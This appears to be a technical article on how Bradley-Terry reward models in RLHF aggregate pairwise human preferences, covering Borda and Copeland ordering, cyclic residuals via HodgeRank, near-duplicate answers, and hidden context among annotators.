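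Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia showed in 2020 that, when some pairs are compared more often than others, the fit can depart from an order on which all the majorities agree (reported in Xiao, Shi and colleagues, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, 2025). The votes on A, B and C show that this can also happen when every pair is compared equally often.

If the model is true, the fit handles uneven comparisons better than a plain average of wins. An item that meets only weak opponents wins a large share of its comparisons, and the fit corrects for this by taking the opponents' scores into account. Makur and Singh (2024) point out in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* that when some pairs never meet, it is unclear how to define a Borda ranking, and that such a ranking may differ from the Bradley-Terry ranking even if the model holds exactly.

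### A different estimator can give a different order

Makur and Singh estimate Bradley-Terry weights with a random walk between the items instead of maximum likelihood. At each step, the walker picks a possible opponent of the current item at random and moves there with a probability proportional to the opponent's chance of beating the current item. Over a long walk, the share of time spent at each item serves as its weight. If the model is true, these shares are proportional to the true weights, so the random walk and maximum likelihood recover the same ordering from the true probabilities.

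If the model is false, the random walk and maximum likelihood can produce different rankings. In the example, the walker spends 42.9% of the time at A, 42.1% at B and 15.0% at C, so the random walk ranks A first. Maximum likelihood ranks B first from the same votes and the same model.

Makur and Singh showed that a small departure from the Bradley-Terry model can make the random-walk ranking differ from Borda's when people compare all pairs. They constructed examples with increasing numbers of items. In each, one item has a higher Borda total than another, by an amount that doesn't shrink as items are added, but the random walk ranks it lower. The distance from the nearest Bradley-Terry model, averaged over the pairs, falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of items, so the bound on it with 10,000 items is a tenth of the bound with 100.

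This distance shrinks at the same rate as the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect with a fixed number of comparisons per pair. A barely detectable misfit may therefore be enough to swap two items. However, the Borda totals in these examples sum over all opponents, so a constant difference in the total becomes a smaller difference in the average share of wins as the number of opponents grows. The result also doesn't count against maximum likelihood, which always agrees with Borda's rule when the comparisons are balanced.

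### Near-duplicate answers

The mixture of opponents also changes when several answers have the same content. Language models often produce such answers, for instance by rewording one explanation or changing its length. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of one of the three answers, people split evenly between the copy and the original, and every pair again gets 100 comparisons. The Borda scores of A and B, and with them the fitted order, change as follows.

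| Answers compared | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Fit puts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60.0% | 64.0% | B |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 60.0% | 72.0% | B |
| A, B, C and a copy of A | 56.7% | 56.0% | A, level with its copy |
| A, B, C and a copy of B | 60.0% | 59.3% | A |

Adding a copy of C gives B another opponent that it beats easily, and the gap between the fitted scores of B and A grows from 0.12 to 0.41. Adding a copy of B has the opposite effect, because A gains another opponent that it beats 60 to 40, while B gains only an even contest with its copy. Nobody's preferences change in these cases. A company that entered several almost identical versions of a language model on a leaderboard could shift the order of its competitors in the same way.

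Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues describe, required that when someone adds a near-duplicate of an answer, the two similar answers receive nearly the same reward and the rewards of the other answers hardly change. They proved that the standard fit doesn't meet these requirements and proposed a weighted fit that does.

In the weighted fit, each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. A comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights. Suppose A, B and C have equal weights and C is then duplicated. Each copy gets half of C's weight, so comparisons of A and B with the two copies together count as much as those with the single C did, and the fit returns to its original scores. The guarantee assumes that preference probabilities change smoothly as the answers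 change. Someone must also choose how to represent answers as points in a space and how to measure the distance between them, and these choices determine which answers count as duplicates.

### Labels reduced to majority votes

Many developers who collect several judgments of a pair keep only the majority's choice. Votes of 60 to 40 and 88 to 12 then each count as one win for the favourite. Xiao and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley-Terry model to such labels ranks the answers by Copeland's rule. This follows from the Borda theorem, because an answer's share of wins is now the share of opponents it beats by a majority.

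In the example, A wins both of its contests, B wins one and C wins none, so the order is A, B, C. The likelihood has no finite peak because A never loses, but any mild regularization produces finite scores in that order. With majority labels, a Condorcet winner always comes first, but the fit loses all information about the size of the majorities. If A, B and C formed a majority cycle, each would have one win and the fit would give all three the same score, whether the majorities were 51% or 99%.

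Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why reward models work well in practice. In most datasets only one annotator judges each pair, so every pair has a single winner. They prove that if one answer beats all the others in these labels, the fit ranks it first. They also prove that if the labels form a complete order, the fit reproduces that order.

The guarantee concerns the labels, however, and a single label is weak evidence of what a majority thinks. Suppose one random annotator judges each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both of its own with probability 0.4 × 0.88 = 35.2%. C wins both about 5% of the time, and the labels form a circle the remaining 24%. So the fit puts A alone in first place only 36% of the time, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. A reward model also learns from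 many similar prompts at once. To the extent that it pools their labels, it is again fitting shares such as 60% and 88%, which brings back the Borda order. Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with the majority "largely incidental", a result of developers not paying for a second annotator.

### Reward models that cannot give every answer its own score

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer can take any score. A reward model computes all its scores from one set of parameters, so it may rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Ge, Halpern and colleagues, proves that this happens for some sets of answers and annotators when the reward model is linear, meaning that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of other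 convex losses.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the counterexample, which has six answers. A linear reward could have matched all the majorities, including the unanimous pair, but the fitted reward doesn't match them all.

A smaller case with four answers shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is u times the first feature plus v times the second, and the features are as follows:

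| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | u |
| B | 0 | 1 | v |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 × (u − v) |

The votes on A, B and C are as before. D does as well as C against A and B, but all 100 people prefer D to C. With u = 2 and v = 1, the rewards give the order A, B, D, C, which agrees with every majority. But the fitted values are about 0.89 for u and 1.18 for v, so D's reward is −0.03, below C's.

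D can rank above C only if u is larger than v, and most of the other votes favor a larger v. The unanimous votes favor a larger u, but they have little effect on the parameters because the features of C and D differ by only 0.1. If every answer had a free score, D would rank above C, with 152 wins against 52.

Halpern and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between two things the loss function rewards, the right order and wide gaps. These aims don't conflict when each score can be set independently. When all the gaps depend on the same parameters, the fit may put one pair in the wrong order because doing so improves the gaps on many others. They note that the linear model corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model, and that developers often train the other layers too. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to richer reward models in *Enforcing Axioms for AI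 Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026). These results prove that such cases exist, but not how often they occur with real annotators, who are seldom unanimous.

One repair is to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found that this can make the loss respect unanimous preferences and any order on which all the majorities agree. Xiao and colleagues report that a linear reward fitted to majority labels follows such an order where it can, but may still violate unanimity. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) drops the loss function and writes the requirements as constraints of a linear program. Every solution of its stricter program respects unanimity and the order of the majorities, and puts a Condorcet winner first.

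### The case for and against Borda

Borda's rule favours answers that many people find acceptable. Suppose 60 people rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40 rank them Y, Z, X. X wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its Borda score is 60%. Y wins 40% against X and 100% against Z, so its score is the average, 70%. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore puts Y first, although 60 of the 100 people consider X the best answer. The other 40 consider X the worst, while nobody ranks Y last.

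Supporters of the rule see this as a virtue. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that the rule favours consensus candidates. A developer who has to give everyone the same language model might reasonably prefer Y.

The Borda rule can also be defended on welfare grounds. If the probability that people choose one answer over another rises in proportion to how much more they value it, then an answer's Borda score, which averages over people and opponents, matches its average value up to a change of scale. The rule therefore picks the answer with the most total value. The argument fails if the probabilities level off near 0 and 1, as they do in the Bradley-Terry formula.

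The classic objection, which Halpern and colleagues credit to Balinski and Laraki, is that the rule gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The example also shows that an answer no one wants can decide which of two good ones earns the higher reward. Y comes first only because everyone prefers it to Z. If the developer had left Z out, X would have beaten Y by 60 to 40.

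Whether Y should rank first depends on what the disagreement is about. If people differ in taste, Y may be a fair compromise. But suppose X is correct and surprising, Y is vague, Z is wrong, and the 40 people who put X last misjudged it. The votes would be the same, so the fit would still rank the vague answer above the correct one.

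## What the fit leaves over

The fitted scores for A, B and C match all three win totals but none of the three vote shares. The residual is the difference between an observed and a predicted share. The table lists the third pair as C over A instead of A over C to make the pattern easier to see.

| Pair | Observed share | Predicted share | Residual (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47.1% | +12.9 |
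| B over C | 88% | 75.1% | +12.9 |
| C over A | 40% | 27.1% | +12.9 |

People chose A over B, B over C and C over A more often than the scores predict, by the same amount for each pair. These differences form a cycle, although the votes contain no majority cycle.

### Why the residual is circular

The circle arises because the fitted scores must match each item's total wins, so any surplus against one opponent comes with an equal deficit against the others. A won 12.9 more comparisons with B than the scores predict, so it won 12.9 fewer than predicted with C. B fell 12.9 short against A, so it won 12.9 more than predicted against C.

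With more items, a surplus can spread over several opponents, but it still has to balance at every item, just as the current flowing into each junction of a circuit equals the current flowing out. Any pattern that balances like this is a sum of loops. Jiang and colleagues call such a pattern divergence-free, a term from vector calculus.

The surplus votes balance, but they can make up a larger share of one pair's comparisons than another's. If people compare A with B 300 times and each of the other two pairs 100 times, the surplus is 15.8 votes on each side of the triangle. That is 15.8 percentage points for B over C and for C over A, but 5.3 points for A over B.

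The result also requires that each item's score can be set independently. In the earlier example of a linear reward, the fourth answer, D, had a reward that depended on the same two parameters as the others. D won 152 of its 300 comparisons, but the fitted rewards predict only about 101 wins. The residual is therefore not a sum of loops, which would leave D with no net surplus of wins. A reward model's errors can come from its restricted parameters as well as from cycles in the preferences.

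### The cycle test

A simple test shows, without fitting the model, whether any scores can match the observed shares. The test adds up the log-odds around each cycle, a path along the links of the comparison graph that returns to the item where it started. Xing proves that scores can reproduce all the shares exactly if and only if this sum is zero around every cycle. The proof assumes that the graph is connected and that no share is 0% or 100%.

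In the example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.405, 1.992 and −0.405. They sum to 1.992 rather than 0, so no scores can match the votes.

If the log-odds are score differences, their sum around a triangle is (s_A − s_B) + (s_B − s_C) + (s_C − s_A) = 0, and the terms cancel in the same way around longer cycles. For the converse, let one item R have a score of zero, and let every other item's score be the sum of the log-odds along some path from that item to R. If two paths gave different sums, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero sum, which the condition rules out. The scores therefore don't depend on the path, and their differences equal the log-odds on every link. The product rule for three items is the same condition applied to triangles.

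Jiang and colleagues point out that currency markets have the same structure, with the logarithms of exchange rates in place of log-odds. If the logarithms around a loop don't sum to zero, a trader can make a profit by exchanging money around the loop in one direction. The currencies can have a consistent set of prices only if every loop sums to zero.

The model can always fit the data perfectly when the comparison graph has no cycles. If people compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, scores can match any share who prefer A to B and any share who prefer B to C. Many prompts in reward-model data have only one pair of answers, so a perfect fit on those prompts is no evidence that the model is true.

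### Separating scores from cycles

A failed test doesn't show how large the misfit is. Jiang and colleagues measure it with a method now known as HodgeRank, after Hodge theory. The method treats the log-odds as a flow along the links of the comparison graph and splits it into differences between scores and a cyclic component. In the cyclic component, the flow into each item equals the flow out, and no scores can reproduce it.

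The scores come from least squares, which means that they make the sum of squared differences between the observed log-odds and the score differences as small as possible. If people compare every pair equally often, an item's score is simply its average log-odds against all the items, counting zero for itself. In the example, the scores are:

- A: (0.405 + 0.405) / 3 = 0.270
- B: (−0.405 + 1.992) / 3 = 0.529
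- C: (−0.405 − 1.992) / 3 = −0.799

Subtracting the score differences from the observed log-odds leaves the cyclic component.

| Pair | Observed log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | −0.259 | 0.664 |
| B over C | 1.992 | 1.328 | 0.664 |
| C over A | −0.405 | −1.070 | 0.664 |

The cyclic component is 0.664 on each side of the triangle, one third of the cycle sum. It is orthogonal to the score differences, which means that multiplying the two parts pair by pair and adding the products gives zero. This is because the score differences sum to zero around the triangle and each is multiplied by the same 0.664. The sums of squares therefore add up. The squared score differences sum to 2.98 and the squared cyclic values to 1.32, which together equal 4.30, the sum of the squared log-odds. The cyclic component accounts for 31% of that total for A, B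 and C.

If people compare some pairs more often than others, each squared difference counts in proportion to the number of comparisons. With ℓ for the observed log-odds, the scores solve one linear equation for each item:

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)=\sum_j n_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}$$

Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov proved in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* that such equations have a unique solution, apart from the choice of zero, exactly when the comparison graph is connected. Their data record how strongly a judge prefers one item over another, but the algebra is the same for log-odds. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) gives a version of these scores that weights every pair equally, as a target for ranking language models when the Bradley-Terry model is false.

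Log-odds are impractical as input when a pair is unanimous, because they become infinite. Xing avoids this by adding half a vote to each side, so that one win out of one counts as a share of 75%.

Some reward models also use this split. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), for example, adds a cyclic term to an ordinary reward.

### Triangles and longer cycles

When the comparison graph is incomplete, the cyclic component can be split further into two parts. The curl part consists of loops around triangles. The harmonic part sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop.

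Suppose people compare four items only in a ring, A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and each item beats the next in 60% of comparisons. The graph has no triangles, so checking triangles finds no inconsistency. But the log-odds around the ring sum to 4 × 0.405 = 1.62 instead of 0, and the whole pattern is harmonic. Jiang and colleagues give an example with six items in which every triangle is consistent but the loop through all six is not.

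If people have compared every pair, checking triangles is enough, because any longer loop can be divided into triangles. Jiang and colleagues prove that this also works for an incomplete graph if its triangles fill every loop. They expected the Netflix film data to meet this condition. More than 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but so many customers had rated some films that fewer than 0.22% of the pairs of films had no rater in common. Language models on a leaderboard may have a much sparser graph. The Chatbot Arena sample that Xing analysed, restricted to pairs with at least 100 non-tied votes, had 32 models but only 74 of the 496 possible pairs.

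Jiang and colleagues suggest that the split shows where a ranking is reliable. They argue that if most of the inconsistency lies in triangles, the order of closely ranked items may be doubtful, but the order of widely separated ones can be trusted. Diners' preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, even if the diners agree that the second group is better. However, a triangle can also join the best item, a middling one and the worst. In a complete graph, the cyclic component consists entirely of triangles, wherever they lie in the ranking. A researcher therefore has to look at the individual pairs to find out which parts of the ranking are doubtful.

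### How many independent cycles there are

The number of independent cycles in a connected graph is the number of links minus the number of items, plus one. The log-odds can take a separate value on every link, but the scores have only one free value per item, minus one because the zero point is arbitrary. The remaining degrees of freedom are cyclic. A triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 independent cycle, and the Arena sample has 74 − 32 + 1 = 43.

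In a complete graph, the cyclic component soon has more dimensions than the scores as items are added. Ten items have 45 pairs, which give 9 dimensions for the scores and 36 for the cycles. With 100 items, the scores have 99 dimensions and the cycles have 4,851. Assuming that preferences are free of cycles is therefore a strong restriction. Random error also falls mostly into the cyclic component. If the log-odds for ten items were only noise, equally large on every pair, 80% of their squared size would be cyclic on average. A measured cyclic component therefore needs a significance test before anyone treats it as a real pattern. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) describes such tests.

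With four or more items, the cyclic component can also be split into loops in more than one way. For example, the loop B → C → D → B equals the sum of A → B → C → A, A → C → D → A and A → D → B → A, because each link involving A appears once in each direction and cancels. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov look for the explanation that uses the fewest three-item loops. They show that more than one explanation can tie for the fewest, though they consider such ties unlikely in practice. The size of the cyclic component on each pair is well defined, but assigning it to particular groups of three requires an extra assumption.

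### What the cyclic component costs

Xing puts a price on the cyclic component in terms of the KL divergence, the loss that remains because predicted probabilities differ from true ones. If all the log-odds are small, the best possible scores have an average KL divergence, in nats per comparison, of about one eighth of the squared size of the cyclic component:

$$\min_s\ \sum_{\text{pairs}}\rho_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}_{ij}\;\approx\;\frac18\sum_{\text{pairs}}\rho_{ij}\,c_{ij}^2$$

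Here c is the cyclic component on a pair and ρ is the pair's share of all comparisons. The factor of one eighth comes from two approximations near an even split. Changing the log-odds by x changes the probability by about x/4, and two probabilities that differ by d have a KL divergence of about 2d². Substituting x/4 for d gives x²/8. The best scores can remove everything except c.

For A, B and C, the formula gives 0.664²/8 = 0.055 nats, but the exact loss is 0.041. The formula overstates the loss because 88% is far from an even split. If the log-odds were about a quarter as large, at 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the formula would give 0.0035 and the exact loss would be 0.0034. Because the formula uses a square, preferences about a quarter as strong produce about a sixteenth of the loss.

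Knowing the true shares would improve on guessing 50% for every pair by 0.122 nats. The fitted scores achieve two thirds of that improvement. The loss of 0.041 nats is the remaining third, and it comes from the cyclic component.

The loss is much smaller in the Arena sample. Xing found that the best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, including sampling noise. The formula gives 0.0038 bits, which is only about a tenth too high, even though the largest log-odds were close to 1.8. But a small average loss doesn't guarantee the right order at the top, since ranking B above A instead of tying them lowered the loss by only about 0.001 bits.

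### A pure cycle

In the extreme case, the Bradley-Terry fit discards all of the preferences. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses this case to show why a single reward can fail. The log-odds are 0.693 for each of these pairs and sum to 2.08 around the cycle. Each item wins two thirds of its comparisons with one opponent and one third with the other, so all three win half overall. The fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

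The fit would be the same if the cycle ran the other way, if the majorities were 99%, or if people had chosen by flipping coins. A language model trained to the optimum on these rewards would keep producing the three answers in their original proportions. The fit loses everything that could have been predicted about people's choices, which amounts to 0.057 nats per comparison, close to the 0.060 from Xing's formula.

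Larger majorities increase the loss without changing the scores. Han and colleagues consider a ring of any number of items in which each always beats the next. If every pair in the ring is compared equally often, the best scores predict the votes no better than a coin flip, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats. If the numbers of comparisons differ by at most a factor of c, the loss is still at least (log 2)/c.

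For reward models, part of the loss may come from the features instead. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* proves that the avoidable loss is the sum of two KL divergences. One arises because the features don't distinguish some answers, and the other because no scores match the preferences that the features do capture. In the pure cycle, suppose the features can't tell A from C. On average, A and C win half of their comparisons with B, so every contest looks even and equal scores fit perfectly. The whole loss of 0.057 nats comes from the features. If better features distinguish all three answers, the loss is still 0.057 nats, but all of it comes from the cycle.

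The paper concludes that richer features can make a reward model worse in one respect by exposing more cycles. But they can't raise the lowest achievable overall loss, because a reward model can still be fitted without using them. In practice, adding them can make the model worse if there is too little data to learn how to use them well.

The paper also gives a lower limit on the loss from cycles without assuming small log-odds. For the pure cycle, this limit is about 0.018 nats per comparison of two different answers, roughly a third of the true loss. The theorem covers only rewards whose predicted majorities are no larger than those the features reveal. The paper calls this condition mild, but the best scores for A, B and C violate it, since they predict that A wins 73% of its comparisons with C and the observed share is 60%.

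### Cyclic components without majority cycles

A majority cycle always produces a cyclic component, because the log-odds around it are all positive and so can't sum to zero. The converse is false, since the original votes on A, B and C contain no majority cycle but fail the cycle test by a wide margin.

Okahara and colleagues work out how large a cycle sum has to be before the majorities form a cycle. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, the majorities remain transitive as long as the cycle sum is no larger than the sum of the log-odds of those two preferences. In the example, that limit is 0.405 + 1.992 = 2.40 and the cycle sum is 1.99, so the majorities are transitive. Strong stochastic transitivity is much stricter, because it requires the cycle sum to be no larger than the smaller of the two log-odds. That is 0.405 here, so the example violates it.

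Singh and Davidov show the transition by adding a growing cyclic pattern to fixed scores. The table does the same with log-odds. The scores of A, B and C are 0.5 apart, and each row adds one amount to all three log-odds, those of A over B, B over C and C over A. The last column is the gap between neighbouring scores in the Bradley-Terry fit to the resulting shares.

| Cyclic component | A over B | B over C | A over C | Transitivity | Fitted gap |
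|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 73% | Bradley-Terry holds exactly | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 68% | 68% | 68% | Strong, at its limit | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 73% | 62% | Weak only | 0.50 |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 50% | Weak, at its limit | 0.44 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 88% | 38% | Majority cycle | 0.36 |

Scores can match the shares only in the first row, though only the last row has a majority cycle. The fit ranks the items A, B, C in all five rows.

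A majority cycle can also barely worsen the fit. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with 51% each, the cyclic component is 0.04 on each pair and the loss is 0.0002 nats. The votes of 60, 60 and 88 contain no majority cycle, but their loss is about 200 times as large. The number of majority cycles is therefore a poor measure of how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits. Kendall and Smith introduced a count of this kind in 1940, the number of groups of three items whose preferences form a cycle. Okahara and colleagues object that such counts do not necessarily rise as preferences move further from transitivity.

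### Why the likelihood fit mixes scores and cycles

Least squares recovers a gap of 0.50 in every row of the table because adding a cyclic pattern to the log-odds doesn't change its scores. The gap in the Bradley-Terry fit does change, shrinking to 0.36 in the last row. The cycles therefore alter the Bradley-Terry scores as well as leaving a residual.

Least squares makes the leftover log-odds cancel at each item, while maximum likelihood makes the leftover votes cancel. Because the logistic function is curved, the same change in log-odds moves an 88% share less than a 60% share, so one fit generally can't meet both conditions. In the original example, maximum likelihood leaves 12.9 votes on each side of the triangle, but in log-odds those leftovers are 0.52, 0.89 and 0.58. Least squares leaves log-odds of 0.66 on every side, but it predicts 135.5 wins for B instead of the actual 128.

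The logistic function is almost a straight line near an even split, so the two methods nearly agree there. Xing proved that the difference between their scores shrinks with the cube of the largest log-odds. In the example, their estimates of B's lead over C differ by 0.22, but with log-odds of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, they differ by only 0.004. The separation is therefore nearly exact for closely matched items, such as the top language models on a leaderboard, but less so when some majorities are large.

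A 2023 model by Spearing and colleagues measures cycles by their distance from a Bradley-Terry fit. Okahara and colleagues object that the cycles have already distorted that fit. Least squares avoids this problem but needs a reliable estimate of the log-odds for every pair. With one vote per pair, the estimated log-odds are infinite unless they are corrected, for example by adding half a vote to each side, as Xing does. That correction makes them 1.10 for every winner, whether the true majority is 51% or 99%. Maximum likelihood can use single votes without correction, which is one reason it suits reward-model data, even though its scores include some of the cyclic component.

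## Divided opinion that leaves no residual

A split within a pair leaves no residual of its own, unlike a cyclic component, which shows up as a residual once people have compared enough pairs to close a loop. If 60 of 100 people choose A over B, the fit puts A 0.41 ahead and predicts exactly the observed 60%. The only effect of the 40 people who chose B is to narrow the gap. No one can tell from the scores whether they held a different opinion, guessed or misread the answers.

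### Two populations with the same votes

Suppose again that A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1. In one population, everyone is equally unsure. Each person chooses A over B with probability 2/3, B over C with probability 2/3 and A over C with probability 4/5, and might choose differently tomorrow. In another population, everyone is certain. Each person has a fixed ranking and always follows it, but the rankings differ:

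| Ranking | Share of people | Number in every 105 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8/21 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 4/21 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 8/35 | 24 |
| B, C, A | 2/35 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 2/21 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 1/21 | 5 |

Of the 105 people, 70 (40 + 20 + 10) rank A above B, 70 (40 + 24 + 6) rank B above C, and 84 (40 + 20 + 24) rank A above C. These shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5, the same as in the other population. The Bradley-Terry model fits both populations perfectly with the same scores, so a good fit is not evidence that people agree.

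The proportions in the table come from the Plackett-Luce model, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) presents as the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. The model fills the places from first to last, choosing each item from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21.

Other mixtures of fixed rankings fit equally well. The three shares stay the same if 35 of the 105 people rank the answers A > B > C, 35 rank them A > C > B, 14 rank them B > A > C, and 21 rank them B > C > A. Nobody in this mixture puts C first, but up to a fifth of people do in other mixtures with the same shares.

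The difference matters to a developer deciding whether a language model should adapt to its user. When everyone is certain, A is the favourite of only 60 people in 105, so a model that adapted could please the other 45 better. Adapting would not help if everyone were equally unsure, because users' preferences would not differ.

### Unsure, divided or indifferent

A vote can also split because people have no preference and the form makes them choose anyway. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out which mixtures of these causes can produce a given vote, assuming that people without a preference choose at random. Three populations that all split 60 to 40 show how wide the range is:

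| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees | Would tick "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always choose A, 80% have no preference | 48% | 40% | 80% |

Anonymous forced choices can supply only the first column of figures, which is the same in every row. Saravanan and colleagues proved that no test based on such choices can separate populations like these, however many people vote. The other two columns can separate them. The gap between the first two columns of figures equals half the variance, across people, of their average answer (with A coded as +1 and B as −1). Asking people twice therefore measures how far their stable opinions differ, while a "no preference" option measures indifference, so neither can replace the other.

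Saravanan and colleagues simulated three kinds of question with matching vote shares. One kind called for averaging out noise, another for adapting to the user, and the third for asking people more. A rule that used only the votes did little better than chance at telling them apart, but one that also used repeated answers and abstentions identified all three reliably. The method assumes that, given a person's underlying leaning, their second answer doesn't depend on their first. Real annotators may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more certain than they are.

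### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions. The reward model has to give each answer one score, so it averages over the hidden context, and with balanced comparisons it ranks the answers by Borda score.

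Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 of 100 users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and 20 gain 10 units. The average effect is a gain of 1.2, but the vote is 80 to 20 against. If the 20 gained only 1 unit each, the average would be a loss of 0.6, but the vote would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no learning method can always recover the order of average values from such votes, even with unlimited data. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result to people whose choices are noisy, including people who each follow the Bradley-Terry model.

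Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank answers by average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and a mild further condition holds. Careless slips might produce deviations like these. The Pell Grant example doesn't fit, because opinions about one answer vary far more than opinions about the other.

Even if every person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, strong preferences count for less than they should because the probabilities level off near 0 and 1. Doubling the difference in value between two answers from 2 to 4 raises the chance of choosing the better one only from 88% to 98%. *The Sign Estimator* (2026) also finds that, when people differ, standard fitting gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

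Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect with summaries of different lengths. One third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values of the long and short summaries, and the rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries each average 1.33, while the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it gets the highest score.

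Comparing some options more often than others can also change the order. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each option. Uneven comparison could change the Borda order in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136.

### Scores with a spread

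Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one version, a network produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. The probability that people choose answer a over answer b is then

$$p_{ab}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread pulls the probability towards 50%. If an answer does only slightly better than even against poor answers and only slightly worse than even against good ones, the fit gives it a wide spread. A second version divides the score range into steps and estimates a probability for each.

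Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Merging the two halves without labels turns the annotators' instructions into hidden context. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for each answer. When they modeled each answer's scores as a normal distribution, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It fell to 0.53 for the merged data, so the method detected the conflict without access to the instructions.

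They also collected pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one.

| Reward | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
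| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean of a stepped distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Lowest 1% point of that distribution | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each answer by the mean of its distribution made the reward model worse than an ordinary one. The improvement came from using the low end of the distribution instead, which penalises answers that some annotators would rate very badly. The experiment only compared rewards and did not train a chatbot on them.

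A spread fitted to anonymous choices still depends only on the vote shares, so it would be the same for the population in which everyone is unsure and the one in which everyone is certain. The method can detect disputes that distort the pattern of votes across many answers, as in HH-RLHF, but not disputes in which the votes fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

### Why more votes do not reveal types of annotator

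Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that if annotators belong to a few types with different tastes and each makes a single pairwise choice, it may be impossible to discover the types, even with infinitely many annotators. In their counterexample, half the annotators have some set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite. If someone in the first half would choose an answer with probability p, someone in the second would choose it with probability 1 − p. Every vote therefore splits evenly, whatever the tastes are and however strong, and the data look the same as if everyone had flipped a coin.

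Choices among three answers can distinguish a divided population from one choosing at random. Suppose the answers are curt, moderate and effusive, with positions −1, 0 and 1 on a scale of warmth. One of two equal camps values each answer at twice its position, and the other at minus twice its position. Under Luce's choice axiom, each camp picks its favourite extreme 87% of the time and the moderate answer 12% of the time. Overall, the moderate answer gets 12% of the choices and each extreme gets 44%, whereas random choice would give each answer a third. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, which shows that one such choice per person is enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires rewards to be weighted sums of known features, those features to vary enough, and each person's choices to follow Luce's formula.

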